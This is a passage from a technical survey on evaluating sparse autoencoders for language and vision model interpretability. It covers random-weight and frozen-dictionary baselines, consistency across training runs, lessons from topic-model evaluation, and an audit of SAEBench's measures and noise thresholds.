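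Suppose 80 of 100 latents from a trained language model get a good description score, but so do 60 of 100 latents from a model with random weights (invented figures). A latent from the trained model is only 80/60 ≈ 1.3 times as likely to get a good score as one from the random model, so a good score is very weak evidence that the trained model learned the concept. All 80 descriptions may still be correct, but the evaluator needs other evidence that training produced the latents.

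### What to randomise

The evaluator can randomise the model, the dictionary or the activations, and each choice tests a different claim:

| Random part | What stays the same | What a high score on the null would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The texts or images, and the training of the dictionary | The score doesn't show that the model learned the concept |
| The dictionary | The trained model and its activations | The score doesn't show that training the dictionary found the concept |
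| The activations | The scoring procedure | The score hardly depends on the inputs at all |

A dictionary can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might easily beat an untrained dictionary because it has learned the topics of the texts, but a dictionary for a random network might learn the same topics.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on four altered versions:

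- In one version, they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each table of weights.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start and end of the model.
- A third version had the weights that Pythia started with, before any training.
- The noise control had the trained weights, but each token's embedding was fresh noise every time, so the word "kilogram" never had the same vector twice.

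They drew 100 latents from each SAE and scored their descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models, where random versions scored relatively low. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered was uninformative because a random model predicts text badly with or without the reconstructions.

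A random network can produce high description scores because it still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore give a word like "kilogram" its own latent, and the description "fires on the word 'kilogram'" is then accurate and should score highly. The noise control removes this consistency, which is probably why its scores drop sharply.

If that is the explanation, latents from random networks should mostly respond to single tokens. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. With $p_v$ for the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

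$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A latent that fires only on "units" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on "kilograms", "miles", "hours" and "tons" has 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

Entropy distinguished the trained model from the random baselines, which the description scores could not do, but higher entropy isn't always better. The noise control had high entropy at every layer because its latents fired on many unrelated tokens. High entropy is a good sign only if the latent also has an accurate description. Low entropy doesn't rule out a learned concept either, since a latent that tracks one word may well be useful to a trained model.

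### Structure that was already in the text

One reply to these results is that the SAEs found something real in the random networks. Suppose the activations entering a layer are a sum of a few features, $x = \sum_i c_i f_i$, where most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero. Multiplying by a table of random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_i c_i\,(W f_i)$$

The multiplication changes only the features' directions. The same features are still present on the same inputs with the same strengths, so an SAE that could find them before the multiplication may also find them afterwards.

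Real networks also have non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network. SAEs could still reconstruct the outputs sparsely, but this was also largely true when the inputs were noise. Random networks may therefore create apparent structure as well as preserve it. The researchers don't determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

If preservation is the main cause, the latents may correspond to real factors in the text, and the only mistake would be to claim that the model had to learn them. Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average description score as evidence that SAEs capture what trained models learn, but they don't conclude that SAEs fail to capture it.

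Other experiments have found a clear difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found one in the description scores for a one-layer language model, which fits the wider gap in the smallest Pythia models. In chess, SAEs could reconstruct the board from a trained network's activations but hardly at all from a random network's. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data, because concepts in language tend to be rare and this sparsity coincides with meaning, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

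The choice of score may matter as much as the choice of data. To represent a knight on f3, a network has to compute the position from a list of moves, which a random network can't do. But a feature can get a good description score for any pattern that can be described, including the presence of a particular token. A better test of what a language model has learned would therefore use concepts that can't be identified from a single token, such as whether "bank" means a riverbank in a given sentence.

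### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and restricted what the SAE could learn. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, along with three baselines that each had a part fixed at, or held near, random values. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the averages over three training runs were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
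|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder's directions are random and stay fixed, so training can only change when each latent fires and how strongly. With JumpReLU SAEs, this baseline explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. The random directions carried some information about the model, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as its real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, the explained variance fell to 46%.

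On editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 in single runs with an L0 of 160 or more, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. Making no edit scores about 0.5, so the frozen decoder achieved at most about half of the trained SAE's gain over no edit.

The frozen encoder's random weights determine which activations each latent responds to, and training sets only the thresholds and directions. About 30% of its latents still had description scores above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This may be another case of the BERT illusion, in which a random direction can pick out something describable because the trained model has already grouped similar texts together.

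The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. This baseline came closest to full training, with a description score of 0.88 against full training's 0.90, and its editing score was slightly higher than full training's.

Korznikov and colleagues say in their summary that the baselines match trained SAEs on description scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The editing figure, and apparently the description figure, come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing figure comes from the fully frozen one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. For example, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.72 on probing with five latents, against 0.85 for the trained SAE.

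### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

The limit of 0.8 sounds strict, but it leaves a lot of room. Let $s$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature at right angles to it, both of length one. Training can move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,f$$

This also has length one, since $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Its cosine with the starting direction is 0.8, which satisfies the limit, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02. A latent that started out unrelated to the feature can therefore end up clearly pointing towards it.

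Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has less than a one in $10^{315}$ chance of lying within reach of any of the starting directions. This shows that practically no latent can match a feature exactly, but nearly all latents can still move most of the way to a cosine of 0.6 for any feature.

Tighter limits suggest that the movement matters:

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest cosine with a feature at right angles to it | Explained variance | Editing |
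|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The last row uses directions drawn uniformly at random, as the soft-frozen versions do. Letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees, the limit in the third row, recovers most of the lost performance on both measures. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore better described as an SAE with restricted learning than as a random SAE.

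Using either frozen decoder as a null test for description scores and probing has a second problem. Both scores depend only on when and how strongly the latents fire. The encoder determines this, and in these baselines it trains freely. The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison, and it did worse on both.

The editing results also varied between models and layers. At a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama 3 8B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.53 and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. If making no edit scores about 0.5, the trained SAEs were hardly editing anything in these cases, so we can learn little from their close match with the baselines.

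The trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equally good.

The baselines still set a useful minimum. A probing score of 0.72 is much less impressive when an SAE with random directions can reach 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high random score partly to dictionary size, since with 73,728 latents, some will match almost any label by chance. They recommend training all three baselines for every new type of SAE and examining the gap on each measure separately.

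### Untrained dictionaries for vision models

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs for the vision model CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with latents whose activations were random. They used a trained CLIP in every comparison.

The monosemanticity score, which measures whether a latent's images look alike, barely changed even when the latents fired at random. The bird photographs all look fairly similar, which may have hidden a difference, but the score was just as insensitive on the everyday scenes in COCO. The researchers averaged the score over all latents, although its inventors meant it for single ones, so a few excellent latents could have gone unnoticed.

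A score called CKNNA did worse, because it was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. It measures whether images that were close together in the vision model's activations stay close together after encoding. The result is plausible because random weights tend to preserve the distances between images, whereas training makes latents selective. An evaluator who used CKNNA to choose between dictionaries could pick one that had learned nothing.

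Matching latents with human labels passed the baseline test, because untrained and random latents scored clearly lower than trained ones. The test with edited images separated the two groups best, with baseline scores close to zero. A latent that matches "striped belly" by chance is unlikely to switch on when an image editor adds the stripes.

These results show that training the SAE made a difference, but not that CLIP had to learn the concepts, because nobody randomised CLIP. A vision network with random weights might also give striped and plain bellies different activations.

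### Training the same dictionary again

Another check is to repeat training with the same model, data and settings, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, close to its final 86%, while most of its directions were still near their random starting values. If SAEs can do well without moving far from where they start, there is little reason to expect two SAEs with different starting values to learn the same dictionary.

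To compare two dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose paired their latents one to one, once by the encoder's weights and once by the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two random directions practically never reach 0.7 in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so such matches aren't due to chance. They used this definition to measure the 30% overlap in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had about 131,000 latents. Smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents, shared 42%.

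They then trained seven more SAEs for Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A latent with probability $p$ of reappearing in a new run is missing from all eight with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 0.4% for $p = 0.5$ and 6% for $p = 0.3$. Most of these latents must therefore be quite unlikely to reappear, whereas a latent missing from a single second run may be missing by chance.

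Gerasimov and colleagues could estimate this probability directly because they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Their rule for a match was looser, since they compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a counterpart. Their dictionaries were also half as large as those for Pythia, and Paulo and Belrose had found more overlap between smaller dictionaries.

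### Consistency as a requirement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should routinely report how well repeated runs agree. If the dictionary changes with every run, researchers have to interpret its latents again each time, and findings about individual latents are hard to replicate. The paper uses the MCC, the average cosine of paired directions, to compare two learned dictionaries instead of a learned and a true one. TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M reached an MCC of 0.80.

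This figure is closer to the 42% above than it looks. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and half had 0.62, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries and chose the settings that gave the best agreement.

They offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose that no two different combinations of $k$ latents produce the same activations, and that each dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly with $k$ latents per input. Given the right examples, the two dictionaries must then be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. The number of examples in the theorem is

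$$n = k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. For 16 latents with 3 active, this is already 940,800. In a test of that size, TopK reached an MCC of 0.97 with the true features after seeing only 50,000 examples, so the theorem asks for more data than training may need. But SAEs on real models don't reconstruct perfectly, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Agreement was also higher for latents that fire more often. In Pythia, the average cosine between partners rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. The "units of measurement" latent in GPT-2 fires about 130 times per million tokens, and latents in that frequency range averaged 0.84. When GPT rated the similarity of paired latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, the pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7 and those with the highest averaged 8.3, so latents that point the same way usually mean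 similar things.

Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable across repeated runs than the older ReLU SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement, since training doesn't move a latent that never fires towards any particular direction.

### Runs that start from the same place

In vision, Fel and colleagues proposed A-SAE partly to make dictionaries more stable. It builds its directions from real activations. On DINOv2, a relaxed version had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.54 for TopK, and explained almost the same amount of variance.

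*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this stability to how the directions are initialised. A-SAE first uses a clustering algorithm to summarise the activations as a fixed set of points, and each direction starts at one of them. Because the points were the same in every run, the dictionaries were identical before training began. The TopK SAEs started from different random directions, so their dictionaries could only become similar through training.

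On a layer of Pythia 160M, A-SAE's advantage disappeared when Brzozowski and Chung gave it random starts too. After 50 million tokens, the average distance (one minus the cosine) from a direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35 for A-SAE and 0.17 for TopK. With the shared start, A-SAE's average distance had been zero throughout.

They also found that cosines can exaggerate agreement when activations lie far from zero, because all directions near the data then point roughly the same way. For DINOv2, the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.30 with each other, which fell to about zero after they subtracted the mean activation.

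This removes most of the reason to treat A-SAE's stability as evidence that its concepts are real, because a dictionary frozen at the same random values in every run would be perfectly stable. It doesn't affect A-SAE's high scores for detecting objects in collages, which didn't depend on comparing runs.

The same problem can arise by accident. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection. Another team had matched latents between neighbouring layers of that collection, and the shared seed probably helped. Evaluators who compare dictionaries should check that the starting directions differ, and ideally plot the distance between runs from the beginning of training.

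### Concepts that appear in only one run

A latent that never reappears could be an accident of training or one of many valid ways to describe the activations. Some evidence supports the first view. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable GPT-2 latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less than half as often. Removing them harmed explained variance and next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for the lower firing rate.

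The unstable latents also tended to respond to more superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. GPT-5 predicted whether a latent was stable from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

Many latents that appear in only one run are still interpretable. One that Paulo and Belrose found responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, although the closest latent in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. The pattern seems too specific to be an accident, so the second SAE probably used its limited number of latents for something else.

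Sometimes the second run divides the same information among its latents differently. Suppose it has three latents along $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, while the first run has one along $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$. That latent has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the three, so it counts as unshared, but adding the three in equal amounts reproduces it exactly. This could explain why the region spanned by Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents as a group reappeared even though the individual latents did not.

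That finding gives only weak support to any particular latent. The region had an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and a random direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside a region that large. An evaluator who wants to defend a latent in this way should show that a few latents from another run can reproduce it, and do so much better than they reproduce random directions.

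Runs can also disagree when a dictionary has more latents than there are features to find. In one artificial test by Song and colleagues, SAEs with 160 latents matched the 80 true features with an MCC of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. Their explanation is that several latents can represent the same feature, so different runs arrive at different but equally good solutions. Part of the gap also comes from how the scores are calculated. The comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while the comparison between runs uses all 160, including the 80 surplus ones.

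Stability depends heavily on the settings, so it's hard to treat it as a property of the concept alone. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per input, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. If only stable latents counted as real, raising that number to 256 would make nearly every concept unreal. The paper also shows that six statistics from a single run can predict which latents are stable, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. An evaluator who can't do repeated runs could use these predictions to decide which latents to check first.

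Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that a latent is right, either. For example, every run could learn the combined beak-and-feathers latent, which matches neither feature, and the runs would still agree perfectly. Agreement would then be higher than recovery, so it isn't always the practical lower bound on recovery that Song and colleagues describe.

A latent that doesn't recur across runs is therefore a poor candidate for a list of the model's basic units, but it can still track a factor in the data or affect the output, and evaluators can test both directly. A latent that does recur needs further tests, because it may not depend on what the model learned. A latent for the token "file", for example, could appear in every run on both a trained model and a scrambled one. An evaluator can check for this by training several SAEs on each model and looking for latents that recur only on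 the trained one. The evaluator has to compare latents between models by the inputs they fire on, because scrambling the weights changes all the directions.

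## When the measures disagree about which method is better

A discovery method can come first on one measure and last on another. Researchers who study topic models, which find themes in unlabeled text, ran into this problem long before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular.

### Topic models

A topic model produces a set of topics, each assigning a probability to every word. A topic about painting, for example, gives high probabilities to "artist", "gallery" and "museum". Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to documents left out of its training data.

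Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues compared held-out likelihood with human judgement in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They trained three kinds of topic model (pLSI, LDA and CTM) with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and kept a fifth of the articles for testing. For each question in the human test, eight online workers saw a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another, and had to pick the intruder. One LDA topic had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" instead of the real intruder, so the topic scored badly.

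CTM had the best likelihood in three of the six combinations of corpus and number of topics. It was best in five on a second measure of prediction, the average rank a model gave to the words that appeared in an unseen article. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave each word about 4% more probability than LDA. But CTM's topics did worst with the human judges, and across the models, better likelihood tended to go with worse intruder scores.

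The test may explain part of this. Chang and colleagues point out that CTM allows topics to be correlated, so its intruders may come from closely related topics and be harder to spot. However, CTM also did worse on a second test, in which people saw the start of an article and had to pick the topic the model had not assigned to it.

Researchers then looked for an automatic score that agreed better with people. Most chose normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other. For two words $i$ and $j$ it is

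$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of short passages that contain word $i$ and $P(i,j)$ is the share that contain both. The score is 1 if the words always occur together and 0 if they do so only as often as chance predicts.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed forty papers on neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none included a systematic human evaluation. They then compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. They tried 164 settings for each model, kept the settings with the highest NPMI, and had at least 15 people judge each topic.

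D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, and LDA came second. People were better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher, and the differences were small. Average accuracy at finding intruders was between 70% and 80%, and average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3.

The two human tests also gave conflicting results for individual topics. People gave only 1.6 out of 3 to a topic of financial abbreviations such as "otc" and "qtr", yet 77% found its intruder. They gave 2.6 to a topic of words from death notices, such as "condolences" and "mourns", but only 23% found its intruder.

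NPMI gives higher scores to rare words, which partly explains why D-VAE does well on it. Suppose two words each occur in 1% of passages, and half of the passages with one also contain the other. Their NPMI is $\log 50 / \log 200 \approx 0.74$. If both words are a hundred times rarer but overlap just as much, it rises to $\log 5{,}000 / \log 20{,}000 \approx 0.86$. People said they knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and ETM, but only 70% for D-VAE. When the researchers excluded answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose considerably. Someone who trades shares might find the financial topic clear, so its low rating partly reflects what the judges knew.

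Hoyle and colleagues also estimated how often an automatic score is wrong when it finds a significant difference between two sets of 50 topics. Depending on the score and the corpus, people judged the two sets equally good in 19% to 48% of these cases. Earlier researchers had found that NPMI agreed with people, but they had tested it only on older kinds of topic model. An automatic score can therefore become less reliable as researchers develop new methods, and the same could happen with SAEs.

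### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench so that researchers would not have to rely on reconstruction and sparsity alone. The team ran its eight evaluations on more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Six of the evaluations are loss recovered, description scores, sparse probing, absorption, the editing test based on RAVEL, and a test of whether removing latents makes a model forget facts about biology. The other two set latents to zero and measure the effect on probes, which are simple classifiers.

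Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, such as one trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. This probe will learn gender as well as profession. The evaluator then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on biographies where gender and profession are unrelated. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, and an unbiased probe reaches 90%, the score is $(69-60)/(90-60) = 0.3$.

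Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several professions. The evaluator zeroes the latents most associated with one profession, such as nursing. If the nurse probe loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the other probes lose 2 on average, the score is 0.18. In both tests, the evaluator must choose how many latents to zero.

At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight evaluations (absorption, sparse probing, editing, SCR and TPP), but they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Larger dictionaries generally had better loss recovered and description scores, but worse absorption for every SAE type and worse SCR for most. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on SCR in Gemma 2 2B but not in the smaller Pythia 160M.

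Karvonen and colleagues decided against combining the evaluations into one score, since any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide these trade-offs.

### An audit of the benchmark

In May 2026, Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six evaluations: SCR, TPP, description scores, editing, and two versions of sparse probing. The original version uses 5 datasets, and the newer one uses the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

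The audit first measured how much each score changes when nothing about the SAE changes. Chanin ran every evaluation five times on one SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and varied only the random seed of the evaluation:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
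| Description score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, zeroing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, zeroing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies to a comparison of two SAEs with one run each. If the standard deviation of a score is $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the 95% threshold is $2.776 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$. For TPP, this threshold is almost as large as the score.

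Chanin then followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Most scores rose, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when the evaluator zeroed 50 or more latents, and rose for all four with 10 or fewer. SCR with the usual 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a bad measure. I don't think a fall is conclusive, because training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could get better at both while separating concepts less well. It is harder to explain why TPP rose or fell depending on how many latents the evaluator zeroed.

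The results on artificial data are stronger evidence. Chanin adapted probing, TPP and SCR to SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and applied them to 35 SAEs of five types. A good score should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC, which measures how well they recovered the true features. Probing with 16 latents had rank correlations with MCC of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the kind of concept. TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, so with 500 latents the SAEs that had recovered the features better usually scored worse.

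SCR also failed on a perfect dictionary, which Chanin built from the 4,096 most frequent true features, with latents that fire exactly when those features are present. With 10 latents zeroed, this dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because it has only one latent for the unwanted feature, so the evaluator also removes nine others that the probe may need.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Without them, Matryoshka SAEs lead on three of SAEBench's six remaining evaluations instead of five of eight. One of the three is absorption, which the audit did not cover because that evaluation diagnoses a specific fault.

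Probing did best in this test, but with 16 latents it barely distinguished the SAEs. Nearly all of them detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Description scores and editing need real language, so nobody can check them on this kind of data.

Chanin did check them on Gemma 2 2B with two damaged dictionaries. In one, the latents fired as before but had each other's directions. In the other, all the weights were random, with about the same number of latents active:

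| Score | Trained SAE | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Description score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and description scores ignore the directions, so shuffling them makes no difference. Editing uses the directions, and its score collapses.

### How far the rankings agree

The four SAEs that Chanin followed through training were deliberately different. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, each with either 50 or 100 active latents. Across the 30 scores that distinguished them, the average rank correlation between two scores was 0.44. A second group consisted of four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Their average correlation was 0.08, so the ranking by one score was almost no help in predicting the ranking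 by another.

A correlation of 0.44 still leaves plenty of room for the winner to change. With four SAEs, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an SAE's two ranks. If one score ranks the SAEs A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, C, A, D, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and $\rho$ is 0.4. The first score's winner comes third on the second. Both averages come from only four SAEs, and they count SCR and TPP several times with different numbers of latents, so they are rough estimates.

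Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka versions three times. On 25 of 34 scores, the best version changed with the training seed. Some differences did hold across seeds, so the versions are not equally good in every respect. Their order on explained variance was the same every time, with the one-dictionary version first. The two-dictionary version always did best at probing with five latents on the 113 datasets. Because these two measures disagree consistently, more runs would not resolve the disagreement.

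### Which differences are large enough

Chanin's figures for two SAEs of different sizes show how a comparison works in practice:

| Score | About 65,000 latents | About 16,000 latents | Difference | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0 | 0.004 |

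If these were single runs, an evaluator could conclude that the larger SAE has better description scores but not that the smaller one is better at probing. In fact, each figure is an average of five runs, which makes it more precise. The standard error of the difference for probing on 5 datasets is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.009^2 + 0.004^2}{5}} \approx 0.0044$$

so the difference of 0.034 is nearly eight standard errors and is not rerun noise. The larger SAE wins on descriptions and the smaller one wins on this probing test. With 113 datasets, the smaller SAE's advantage disappears, so it probably depended on which five datasets SAEBench used.

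The same thresholds give a first check on published results:

| Comparison | Scores | Difference | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description scores of the four best SAE types in Jin and colleagues' study | 0.930 to 0.931 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Description scores, trained and soft-frozen SAEs | 0.90 and 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, trained and frozen-decoder SAEs | 0.72 and 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
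| Probing with five latents, trained and frozen-decoder SAEs | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.012 |

The last three comparisons come from Korznikov and colleagues. Only the five-latent probing gap clearly passes. The description gap of 0.02 seems to pass, but the scores are rounded to two decimals, so the true gap could be as small as 0.01. The one-latent probing gap fails as a single-run comparison, but the researchers averaged three runs. If the noise were the same, averaging would lower the threshold to about $0.035/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.020$, and the gap would probably pass.

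The noise may well differ, however. In Chanin's smaller SAE, the standard deviation for one-latent probing was 0.004 instead of 0.009, which would lower the single-run threshold to about 0.016. For description scores, it rose from 0.003 to 0.010 when Chanin tested 200 latents instead of 1,000. Jin and colleagues tested 128 per SAE, so their threshold should be higher than 0.016. Evaluators should therefore rerun the evaluation on their own SAEs and calculate a threshold from the results.

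The thresholds also cover only repeated evaluations of the same SAE. Comparing methods requires allowing for differences between training runs too. Among the four Matryoshka versions, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in one-latent probing on 5 datasets, and the choice of version for only 5%. Evaluating one SAE of each kind many times would measure the difference between those two SAEs precisely without showing which method is better.

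### One method under each kind of evidence

Matryoshka SAEs appear in enough studies to show how much a verdict can depend on the evidence:

| Evidence | Result for Matryoshka SAEs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at equal L0 | Worse than TopK and BatchTopK | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Variety of phrases describing the top images | Among the most mixed of five models | Alshami and colleagues |
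| Visual clusters among the top images | The least mixed of the five | Alshami and colleagues |
| User studies of examples | Mostly one meaning per concept | Earlier studies that Alshami and colleagues cite |
| Description scores | No clear winner against BatchTopK, because the spread between SAEs is comparable to the noise | Chanin |
| Recovery on SynthSAEBench | Best of five types | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
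| Recovery on SynthSAEBench, with different training and another measure | Worst of four types | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Sparse probing | Best of seven types at typical L0 | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Labels and edited bird photographs | Better matches went with better responses to edits, unlike for TopK | Klotz and colleagues |
| Editing facts in the model | Best of seven types at typical L0 | Karvonen and colleagues |

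Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Matryoshka training somewhat reduces reconstruction accuracy but discourages the SAE from splitting broad concepts into fragments. Unsurprisingly, these SAEs do worse on reconstruction and better on probing and editing. A researcher might choose TopK to replace a layer's activations and Matryoshka to get a single latent per concept.

The two results on image examples are a real conflict, because both measures are supposed to show how many meanings a concept mixes. The two results on recovery are too, because they come from the same artificial data. In both cases, someone has to find out which measure or training run went wrong.

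### Ways to respond

One response is to treat human judgments as the standard and keep only the automatic scores that agree with them. Alshami and colleagues did this when they preferred the visual measure to the phrase-based one. But in the topic-model study, people's answers depended on the task and on which words they knew. Hoyle and colleagues suggest starting from the needs of the people who will use the topics. For SAEs, this would mean, for example, asking lawyers to judge a latent for legal citations. Human judges also can't tell from examples whether a model uses a concept.

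Another response is to require random baselines, which show how much of a score comes from training. In Chanin's test, random weights already reached 0.744 on five-latent probing, so the trained SAE's 0.858 was an improvement of only 0.114. Baselines can also show that a score is a poor test of what the decoder learned. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with soft-frozen decoders matched, and sometimes beat, fully trained ReLU SAEs on the language model's loss when reconstructions replaced the activations. However, a random baseline doesn't help to choose between two trained SAEs that both beat it.

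Chanin wants better benchmarks, with more varied datasets, more careful training of the probes, and a reproducible choice of latents. The newer probing test suggests that this can work, since its standard deviation for one latent was 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the original. But the 113 datasets still cover only concepts that somebody has labelled, and probing still ignores the latents' directions. Researchers would also need to recheck the benchmarks as new kinds of SAE appear, which topic-model researchers failed to do with NPMI.

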